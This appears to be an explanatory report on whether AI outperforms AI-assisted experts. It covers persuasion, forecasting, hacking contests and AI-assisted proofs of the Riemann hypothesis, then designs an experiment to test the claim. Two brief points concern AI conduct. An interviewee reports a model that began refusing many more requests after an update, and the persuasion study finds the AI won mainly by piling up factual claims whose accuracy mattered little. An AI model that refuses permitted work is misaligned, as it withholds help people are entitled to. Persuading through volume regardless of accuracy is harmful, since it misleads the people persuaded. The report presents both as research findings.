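In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

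Narayanan and Kapoor made this prediction because they think these fields leave little room for improvement. Chess leaves a lot, because people calculate slowly. But chance partly decides elections, so no forecaster can always be right, and they think trained people already forecast about as well as possible. They conceded that the prediction needs more precise wording. For example, people often misjudge how confident they should be, and it isn't clear whether an AI that wins only by avoiding this mistake would count against the prediction.

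A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, described the predictions as already falsified or soon to be. The forecasting prediction now looks doubtful. The persuasion prediction is harder to judge because the main experiment since then tested something different.

### Persuasion: AI against unassisted experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The study recruited 56 elite debaters as persuaders, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions by 6.0 points more than the debaters did.

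Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. The AI then beat them by 4.1 points. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

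An average can hide a few people who are better than the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each of 275 human persuaders was. The highest estimate, for one of the coached debaters, was still 4 points below the AI's. These estimates are rough because each person had only a limited number of conversations, but there was no sign of a group of people who could beat the AI.

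None of these people had AI help while writing. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the conversations. The coached debaters had studied the AI beforehand, much as the amateur who beat KataGo had learned its weakness, but they had to write every message themselves.

This restriction matters because the AI won mainly by writing more. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more such claims changed people's minds more, and the claims' accuracy seemed to matter little.

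A debater who could paste in the AI's messages would get most of this advantage immediately. She could match the AI by sending whatever it wrote, and might beat it by choosing the better of two drafts or noticing that the other person was getting annoyed. She might also make its messages worse. We can't tell from the experiment which would happen. It is strong evidence that AI outperforms the best unassisted persuaders in short text conversations with strangers, but almost no evidence about whether AI outperforms persuaders who can use it.

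Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. People talked with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and Claude about 21 pence more.

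Giving pennies to charity hardly counts as acting against one's self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. Their prediction about persuasion therefore remains untested. A fairer test would measure whether AI can talk people into something they would clearly regret, but it would be difficult to run ethically.

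In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Forecasting: AI against people who may have had AI

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still more accurate than AI. It projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own set of questions. By this the institute meant that it could detect no statistical difference between the two.

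On September 5, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

The people in the Cup may have had help from AI. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) observes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Cup's leading human entrants did this, the AI systems that finished above them outperformed AI-assisted experts. This is the closest any of these contests came to the comparison in OpenAI's definition.

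This comparison is still rough. The final standings don't show which people used AI, which models they had or how much they relied on them. With hundreds of entrants, luck also helps decide who comes first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* calls the AI systems' results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", even though its writer works with Preseen, a company that enters AI systems in the Cup, and so has reason to be impressed.

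Betting markets could provide better evidence, because anyone who trades on them can use AI. FutureSearch, the company whose system came fifth in the Cup, bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the market price. The Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June. That could easily be luck, and many of the traders it bets against are not experts. A steady profit over several years and thousands of bets would be much more convincing.

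Suppose AI and the best human forecasters really are equally accurate. Together they should then do better than either alone, even if nobody can tell which of them is right about a particular question. One common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the person's probability is a and the AI's is b, the score for the average of the two is

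((a+b)/2 − o)² = ½(a−o)² + ½(b−o)² − ¼(a−b)².

The first two terms on the right are the average of their separate scores. The last term is the improvement from averaging their forecasts, which grows with their disagreement. If each scores 0.12 overall and their forecasts differ by 20 percentage points on every question, the averaged forecast scores 0.11.

Averaging a person's forecasts with the AI's can beat the AI alone, even when the AI is the better forecaster. It does so as long as the person's score is worse by less than half the average squared difference between their forecasts, or 0.02 in this example. So a finding that AI matches superforecasters, the best human forecasters, suggests that they can still improve on it.

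That benefit may be hard to keep. Like the insurance reviewer, a forecaster who sees the AI's answer first may move towards it. A second model might also improve the forecast as much as she does, and some of the best forecasting systems already combine models from different firms.

People may have more to add on harder kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that the tournament questions are mostly about whether something will happen, while governments often need conditional forecasts, such as how a vaccine mandate would affect deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on these about a year earlier and found it significantly worse. Experts who spoke to the writer thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

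Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction strictly still holds, since a tie and one tournament win don't show that AI meaningfully outperforms trained people. Neither result compared AI with teams using simple tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought would be hardest to beat. But AI caught up with the best individuals quickly, and if it keeps improving at close to that rate, the prediction will probably fail for individuals first.

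### Hacking: agents, people and an unclear mixture

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into systems set up by the organizers and submit hidden text, called flags, as proof. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training for people and AI agents, ran a contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025. The 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams had 72 hours to solve the same 36 challenges.

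Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio fell to 1.69, although the AI teams were about four times as fast. One human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

The 3.2 figure makes the difference look larger than it was in most of the contest. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged them. A hard challenge that 1% of human teams and 5% of AI teams solved would have a ratio of 5, even though nearly everyone failed. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

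The comparison at the top is also uncertain, because the top 5% of 120 AI teams is only six teams. There were also eight times as many human teams, so the human side had many more chances to produce an exceptional one. At least one human team outscored every AI team that entered, 36 to 32, but we can't tell from this how equal numbers of teams would have compared.

It isn't clear how much people contributed to the AI teams. Hack The Box calls the teams "AI-augmented" and describes people overseeing the agents, while *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes a contest for autonomous agents. 0ca's agent came fifth, capturing 38 of the 45 flags. 0ca started copies of the agent, checked whether they had stopped and encouraged them to try something else when they gave up, but solved no challenges by hand.

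NeuroGrid mostly compared unassisted people with AI working nearly alone if other entrants did much the same, but with AI-assisted people if they helped their agents more. Hack The Box concluded that combinations of people and AI win "at every tier", but the contest had no group of agents working alone, so we can't tell from it whether people improved the agents' results.

The AI teams all failed the same three challenges, which the winning human team solved. An expert who let agents handle the other 33 and then worked on those three might have finished all 36 faster than the human team did. This is only a guess about models from November 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

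Some teams at Hack The Box's 2026 event combined people and AI agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had at least one AI agent account. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags.

These figures don't show that agents made the teams better. As Hack The Box acknowledges, strong teams may be more likely to use agents. The agents' share of the flags is hard to interpret because someone who finds a flag with an AI assistant can submit it from a personal account. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three in 2025, although the challenges had changed. If future contests are no harder, many of the best teams will tie with perfect scores, and the results will be about as uninformative as the draws in correspondence chess.

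### Mathematics: the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians consider it the most important unsolved problem in their field. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, instead of as an ordinary paper.

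The proof appears to be correct. A day later, after people had run several independent checking programs on it, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires that it be published and then survive at least two years of scrutiny, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

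Alpöge's own four-page note is the main source on who did what. He had been planning for the problem since his student days, and he says he guided the work to the right setting by analogy with an easier version. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he credits Claude with the most surprising step, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. They replace an ingredient that a classic argument uses in an easier setting but that is hard to find for whole numbers. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

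Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. In a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?*, he compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

Both accounts describe an assisted expert doing something that unassisted mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years, which would be an extraordinary case of augmentation. The comparison is not quite settled, because a draft of a different proof appeared on the same day. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, found it credible and without major gaps, but TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people later used AI to find possible problems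 in it. If Masullo can fix them, an unassisted person will have solved the problem too.

The proof also doesn't show whether Claude needed Alpöge. The Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many people in mathematics see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone. This view has some support. Anthropic had disclosed in August that it was working on the hypothesis with Claude, but did not expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof. Something changed between August and November. It may have been Alpöge's guidance, but it may also have been a better model or more computing time.

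A correct proof can still leave work to do. Alpöge acknowledges he doesn't yet fully understand the mathematics, and Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." People may contribute a lot by simplifying and explaining such proofs, but a contest that counts only correct proofs would not measure that contribution.

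### Mathematics: AI agents and a disputed race

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved another of the Clay Institute's problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. ETV Bharat reports that the company used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars. It started after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution. Alpöge was one of those rivals, and was working with the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. They were using Claude and OpenAI's own Codex.

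This looks like a race between a large AI system and two experts with AI, in which the AI system finished first. The experts kept working, and on the day of the Riemann announcement they published a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

The comparison was not fair, though, and the agents may not have worked independently of the experts. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route he and Alpöge had been following. Some people have accused OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. If the accusation is true, the agents had help from the experts, but otherwise both groups may have found the same route because it was the natural one to take. OpenAI's staff also chose the problem and when to work on it,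 and they may have paid for far more computing than the two mathematicians had.

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model it had not yet made public. McBurnett confirmed that all the accompanying Lean proofs were internally consistent, though he did not claim to understand them. The release suggests that AI can now produce original mathematics in bulk. But finished papers don't show how often the model failed, and there was no comparison with mathematicians who used the same model on the same problems.

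It is also uncertain how far success in mathematics carries over to other work. Understanding AI suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis may resemble the mathematical work needed to improve AI models, in which case AI research could soon speed up. It also considers the possibility that AI systems can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In that case, a system could be close to supremacy on Cotra's scale in some parts of mathematics and far from it almost everywhere else.

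### Who deserves the credit for joint work?

Forshaw (2026) reported in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that Alpöge's announcement raised "difficult questions". One is how to divide the credit between a person and an AI when only their joint result exists.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard. Suppose that in those few months Alpöge alone had a 2% chance of finding a proof, Claude alone had 30%, and the two together had 90%. Removing Claude would have lowered the chance by 88 percentage points, and removing Alpöge would have lowered it by 60. Those drops add up to 148 points, more than the 90 to be divided between them, because each made the other more useful.

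Economists often divide such gains with the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds by joining first and by joining second. Alpöge would add 2 points if he joined first and 60 if he joined second, so his share would be 31 points. Claude would add 30 or 88, so its share would be 59. This is a reasonable way to split a prize, but it requires knowing each party's chance of success alone and their chance together, and in practice we only know that the pair succeeded.

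OpenAI's definition requires comparing Claude's chance of success alone with the chance of the two together, not dividing the credit between them. Alpöge was very valuable if Claude alone had a 30% chance, but he added nothing to the chance of success if it had a 90% chance, even though he did the same work. The finished proof, the chat history and Alpöge's sincere account of what happened could be identical in both cases.

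Better records would therefore help only up to a point. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of one of his papers as human- or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts, as described in The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. The boundary is still unclear, according to the article, because someone has to write the prompts and select and correct the output. The labels don't show whether the AI would have reached the same result with a simpler prompt or without one of the corrections.

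The direct test is to run the system again without the person. This is now difficult for the Riemann hypothesis because the proof is public and newer models may learn it in training. Testers would need the same version of Claude that Alpöge used, with no internet access and no memory of their conversations. Even then, a single failure would be weak evidence that Claude needed help, since a system with a 30% chance of success fails 70% of the time. Testing the same system on many less famous unsolved problems, some alone and some with an expert, would give a clearer answer.

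| Domain | Comparison made | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | AI against unassisted experts | AI ahead by 4 to 6 points on opinions; a tie at human speed and length | Experts who can use AI during the conversation |
| Forecasting | AI against top forecasters, some of them probably assisted | AI first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup; roughly level on ForecastBench | A record of who used which AI, and teams of experts with the same system |
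| Hacking, 2025 | Agents with an unclear amount of human help against unassisted teams | Agents ahead overall; best human team 36 of 36, best AI team 32 | Separate scores for agents alone and for experts using them |
| Hacking, 2026 | Teams with agents against teams without | Agents in 17 of the top 25 teams | Random assignment of agents, and agents competing alone |
| Riemann hypothesis | An assisted expert against unassisted ones | A correct proof with AI; a rival draft without AI that may have gaps | Attempts by the same version of Claude without Alpöge |
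| Navier–Stokes problem | AI agents against assisted experts | Agents first; experts later published a stronger result | Equal budgets, and proof that the two efforts were independent |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | None | 722 papers from one model | The failure rate, and experts using the same model on the same problems |

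## How should a test of the claim be designed?

Each of the recent contests in persuasion, forecasting, hacking and mathematics lacked at least one comparison that the claim depends on. A test designed to evaluate the claim could include all of these comparisons.

Suppose the task is to make a computer program run as fast as possible on a fixed machine, within a week and without changing what the program does. The testers commission several hundred different programs and keep them secret. An entry's score is how many times faster the program runs at the end of the week. An entry that fails hidden checks of the program's output scores 1, the same as no improvement.

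*Cyborg evals*, a forum proposal for comparing people who use different AI models, recommends optimization problems of this kind because they can still distinguish between strong performers as AI improves. Everyone may soon get full marks on a pass-or-fail test. Speed is also easy to measure, so this test avoids the harder problem of scoring work that people can't check.

### The groups to compare

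Researchers call each group in an experiment an *arm*. In this test, each expert works 40 hours at $150 an hour, which costs $6,000. Experts with AI also get $2,000 of computing. The results in the table are invented.

| Arm | Cost per program | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted experts | $6,000 | 3× |
| Best older assistant alone | $8,000 | 4× |
| Experts with that older assistant | $8,000 | 5× |
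| System alone, small budget | $1,000 | 6× |
| System alone, equal budget | $8,000 | 7× |
| Experts with the system | $8,000 | 5.5× |
| Experts with the system and a one-click option | $8,000 | 6.5× |
| Experts who have studied the system's weak points | $8,000, plus the cost of the study | 8× |

In the one-click arm, the system produces a finished solution alone before the week begins, using $1,000 of the computing budget. The expert can submit it with one click, improve it or ignore it. The experts who have studied the system's weak points get the same option. In the ordinary arm with the system, experts start without a solution and decide how to use the system.

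If these differences are too large to be due to chance, the system meets the older-assistant version of the claim, because it scored 7 and the experts using the older assistant scored 5. The older assistant scored only 4 alone, so the experts improved on its result. If they had scored 4 or less with it, the result would mainly show that a new model beats an old one.

The system also meets the same-system version, because its score of 7 beats both 5.5 and 6.5. The experts who started from nothing scored 5.5, below the 6 that the system reaches alone for $1,000, so they would have done better to let it work alone. The experts with the one-click option improved its solution from 6 to 6.5, but spending the other $7,000 on more computing improved it to 7. People in that arm were therefore useful but not worth their cost, which is roughly what Cotra means by supremacy. Without the small-budget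 run, the testers couldn't distinguish this from a case in which people made the solution worse.

The best-human version of the claim fails because experts who had studied the system's weak points reached 8. To meet it, the system would have to beat those experts, the best individuals in every other arm, and teams. This test could not confirm the general version, which would need similar results across law, medicine, science and most other intellectual work.

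The unassisted experts would decide the outcome only if they did better than every group with AI.

### What counts as "the system"?

A language model can't do a week's worth of programming without a *harness*, software that gives the model its task, runs its commands and controls what it can remember. Changing the harness can greatly change the result.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The second harness also cost less to run, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra scored 96.7% with that harness even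 when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

OpenAI had found something similar two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

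ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the other harness to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. The second purpose is closer to OpenAI's claim, which is about how well AI can perform. But the experts would need the same harness as the system, because if they had only an ordinary chat window, a win for the system might be due to its harness.

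These scores don't test the claim, because the people Astra was compared with had no AI. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize had recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Astra's score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room for a person using Astra to score higher.

A harness can contain a lot of human work. *Cyborg evals* points out that "AI only" is a fuzzy category, since somebody has to write the prompts and build the harness. When Anthropic set a group of agents to build a compiler, an engineer made a custom harness for them. The speed test should allow such preparation, but only before anyone on the AI's side has seen the programs. The testers should fix the model version, harness, instructions, tools and budget before then. After that, restarting a stuck run counts as human help. If the system makes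 ten attempts at a program, the system itself has to choose which one to submit.

Keeping the same model version throughout a test may require help from the company that runs the model. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI affects people's performance. One said that a model had started refusing many more requests after an update and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If such an update came halfway through the speed test, later experts would have a different assistant from earlier ones.

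### Choosing, paying and training the experts

Researchers often choose participants they can afford. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. In a test of OpenAI's claim, students would be too weak as opponents for the system.

An open contest would be a better way to find experts for the speed test. It should let entrants use AI, because a contest without AI might select the wrong people. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested 667 people on reasoning tasks and found that the ability to solve problems with AI is distinct from the ability to solve them alone. People who were better at working out what someone else knows did better with AI, but not on their own.

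The way experts are paid could decide the result of the one-click arm. An expert paid a flat fee could press the button and do no further work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts online made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction, although they also gave its predictions too little weight. A bonus for improving on the system's solution would encourage effort but also risky changes, because an expert would lose nothing by making the solution worse. Paying in proportion to the final score would be better.

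Experts also need practice with the AI. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices may gain little from AI but do much better after six months of learning about it. In the speed test, experts could practise with the fixed version of the system on other programs, seeing how fast each of their solutions ran, until their scores stopped rising. The testers could publish these scores so that readers could tell whether the experts were still learning when they were compared with the system. The system should be able to keep notes from the same practice programs.

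A newer model may come out during a long practice period. The result would still be valid for the version tested, but a company could say that it no longer applied to the current one.

Programmers who will work without AI are becoming difficult to recruit. METR (2026) began an experiment in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, and found that more of them were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so METR thinks its estimate of the benefit is too low. In a METR survey quoted in *Cyborg evals*, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

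*Cyborg evals* also argues that engineers who are used to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before they had it. If so, AI's lead over unassisted people would grow even if AI stopped improving. Comparing AI with assisted people avoids this problem.

Some "human" scores include help from AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used results from experts who had eight hours to score as high as they could on research engineering problems. These experts had access to AI tools, so the paper warns that their scores may be too high. Treating such a score as an unassisted baseline would understate AI's lead over people working without it.

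### Random assignment and fresh tasks

Experts should agree to accept any arm of the test before a computer randomly assigns them to one. If they could choose, those best at using AI would probably choose an AI arm, and the testers couldn't separate the effect of the assistant from the skill of its users. The computer should also decide at random who gets which program.

Cheating is a bigger problem here than in a drug trial, where patients can't easily get the drug some other way. An expert in the older-assistant arm could open the new system in another window, which would shrink the system's measured lead. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops and blocked websites. Others suggested letting people admit to cheating after the study without penalty, so that the researchers can exclude their data. The experts will know which assistant they have, but the people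 who check the programs don't need to know.

The speed test should score what an expert finishes by the end of the week instead of counting working hours. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to measure. Each expert should therefore have only one program at a time.

The choice of coding problems can decide the outcome of a test in advance. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses problems created from 45 templates designed to be intractable for people or AI alone but solvable by the two together. A 2026 summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes gives success rates of 0.67% for AI alone, 18.89% for people alone and 31.11% for people with AI. The results suggest that people can add a great deal on such problems, but they don't show how common such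 problems are in real work.

*Cyborg evals* similarly recommends tasks that are easy for a person with AI and hard for AI by itself. Such tasks suit a study of what people contribute, but they would almost guarantee that OpenAI's claim fails. Choosing only tasks that AI already does well would have the opposite effect. For a fair test, testers could randomly select kinds of programs from the work companies pay engineers to do, and have someone write new examples.

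Before the test, the people running it should also publish which comparison will decide the result, the smallest margin that counts as a win, and the rules for excluding participants. Eight arms give 28 pairs to compare. Even if no arms really differed, a 5% threshold would produce 1.4 "significant" differences on average. Someone who chose the deciding comparison after seeing the results would have a good chance of finding one that seemed to support the claim, or one that seemed to refute it.

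The published plan should also include what each possible result would mean. One interviewee suggested asking experts and decision-makers beforehand how well the tasks represent the real work and what they would conclude from different outcomes. Critics of the test could take part, so that they would raise any doubts about the tasks' relevance before seeing a surprising result.

### Letting people look for weak points

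Before the main test, a group of experts would spend a month searching for the system's weak points. They would have the fixed version of the system, their own AI tools and a set of practice programs. They might find that the system rarely changes how a program stores its data, even when that would save the most time. They would then know to check this first in the main test.

Their advantage on randomly chosen programs depends on how often the weakness comes up. If it affects 5% of programs, and they win every time on those and half the time on the rest, they would win 52.5% overall. Even a large test could easily miss a lead that small. The flaw in KataGo was also rare in normal play, and people could exploit it only because they could steer the game towards it.

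The testers could therefore add a round in which these experts choose the programs from a new collection. The testers should report this round's results separately, since the experts would deliberately choose programs that suit them. If the system lost that round, the loss would matter mainly for uses such as fraud detection, where the system has opponents.

Even if the experts find nothing, the system might still have serious flaws. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study made this point about tests of whether AI helps people cause harm, saying that finding no effect on one route to harm doesn't rule out an effect on others. A report of such a result should therefore include how many people searched, for how long and with what tools. If the developer fixes a flaw, the new version needs a new search.

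### How many comparisons does it take?

The simplest way to score the test is to give an expert and the system the same program and count who makes it faster. If they are equally good, the system wins half the time. Let p be its true win rate. The number of comparisons needed is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1−p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no difference. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a true win rate of 60% requires about 194 comparisons, and 55% requires about 783, because halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number needed.

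The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Even with all 110 in one arm, each providing one comparison, a study could reliably detect only a win rate of about 63% or more.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. If each expert works on five programs, they aren't, because a very good expert will tend to do well on all five. Five wins by one person are weaker evidence about experts in general than one win each by five people. If each expert does m comparisons and the correlation between one expert's results is r, the required number rises by a factor of

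1 + (m−1)r.

If each expert works on five programs and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.4, and the test needs 272 comparisons and 55 experts instead of 194 and 39. With a correlation of 0.3, it needs 427 comparisons and 86 experts. Reusing the system's work causes the same problem. If ten experts compete against a single run of the system on one program, one unlucky run can produce ten losses for the system.

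A test of the best-human version also has to account for luck. If 50 experts each work on five programs, with an even chance of beating the system on each program, there is about an 80% chance that at least one expert will win all five. The testers would have to retest that person on new programs, but 194 week-long comparisons would take one person almost four years. Retesting the best ten experts as a group, for about 20 weeks each, would be more practical. Using the same experts repeatedly is fine in this round because the question is about these ten people rather than experts in general.

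A test can easily find no difference even when one side is better. Suppose experts with the system and the system alone each win 50 of 100 comparisons. The 95% interval for the system's true win rate runs from about 40% to 60%, so either side could have a substantial lead. The testers would need about 1,050 comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing that the true rate lies between 45% and 55%, if it really is 50%.

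Experts' good and bad changes may cancel out, so even an exact tie doesn't show that the experts add nothing. Researchers can check for this in the one-click arm's records, which show how often experts submitted the solution unchanged and whether each change made the program faster or slower.

### What existing designs can show

Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford have proposed something close to this test. In *Position* (2025), they argue that researchers should routinely use "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. Each evaluation specifies who the people are, how they work with the AI and how to score the result.

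Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* writes performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is human time. It recommends reporting f(0, L) for people alone, f(K, 0) for AI alone and f(K, L) for the two together. That covers most of what a test of OpenAI's claim needs. But comparing f(K, 0) with f(K, L) gives the joint effort an expert's time for free. If K is in dollars and the expert costs w dollars an hour, the system meets the claim at equal cost when

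f(K + wL, 0) > f(K, L).

In the invented test, the left side is 7, and the right side is at most 6.5 for experts who haven't studied the system's weak points.

The proposal is also meant to encourage companies to build AI that helps people instead of replacing them. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues for the same change. Neither proposal requires the participants to be top experts, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests crowdworkers as one option. The lab's own evaluations are still in preparation, so the framework provides a way to measure people's contribution but no results yet.

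*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistance without human participants. A less capable AI model acted as the worker on seven realistic work tasks, with advice written by stronger models. The stronger models also did the tasks directly. A panel of AI judges then compared the outputs in pairs without knowing where they came from. The model that was best at doing a task also gave the best help on only two of the seven. On three tasks the worker did better with no advice, and only one model's advice improved its work on average.

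In the speed test, then, the "best older assistant" may not be the highest-scoring model, so the testers should try several with real experts. But the experiment doesn't show whether people could improve on a strong system, because a weaker model lacks an expert's personal experience of a client or workplace and may misuse advice in ways an expert would not.

Other researchers have a model play the human more directly. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), simulated users helped an AI agent with tasks such as airline bookings, bargaining and coding. The agent did better with their help than alone, whichever of four models played the user, but all four could be unrealistic in the same way. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), models told to act like people behave too much alike and cooperate too readily. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, simulated patients benefited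 more from the AI than real people did. Simulations are a cheap way to find faults in a test before people take part, but the test itself needs real people.

In a study of real people, Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised success on reasoning tasks by 29 percentage points, and that a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised it by 23. They call these gains synergy, but this report calls them augmentation because they are measured against people working alone. We can't tell from the gains alone whether GPT-4o would have done better without its users.

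Riedl and Weidmann's statistical method would still be useful in the speed test. It is a form of item response theory, which estimates people's ability and task difficulty together. In the simplest version, someone with ability a solves a task of difficulty d with probability 1/(1 + e^(d−a)). If a equals d, the chance is 50%, and if a is one unit higher, it is 73%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate separate abilities for working alone and working with AI. Testers could use the method to avoid underrating an expert who happened to get the hardest programs.

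*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that experiments comparing people only with and without AI can't show whether the AI replaces what the person was doing, adds to it or produces something that neither had alone. The paper proposes dividing the information that the person and the AI carry about the outcome into four parts: what both provide, what only the person provides, what only the AI provides, and what appears only when the two combine. This could help explain why a person using AI did well. The scores are enough to decide whether the system did better, as long as they include the system's score on its own.

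Tests of the claim also need better reporting of human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on whether AI models could assist with chemical or biological weapons, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how they were recruited. If the human score isn't an average or the same measure as the model's score, developers should explain why. Readers could then tell if a report compared the best of a model's ten attempts with a single attempt by a typical expert. For a claim about people assisted by AI, the report should also name the AI system they used and say how long they had practised with it.

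### The cost, and a cheaper test

With 194 independent comparisons per arm, the hypothetical test would cost roughly $10 million, excluding the cost of commissioning the programs, training the experts and searching for weak points. Such a budget has precedent, since Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GDPval took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars. But GDPval's tasks can be reused, while an assisted arm needs new work from people for every new model, and anyone who took part before may have become better at using AI.

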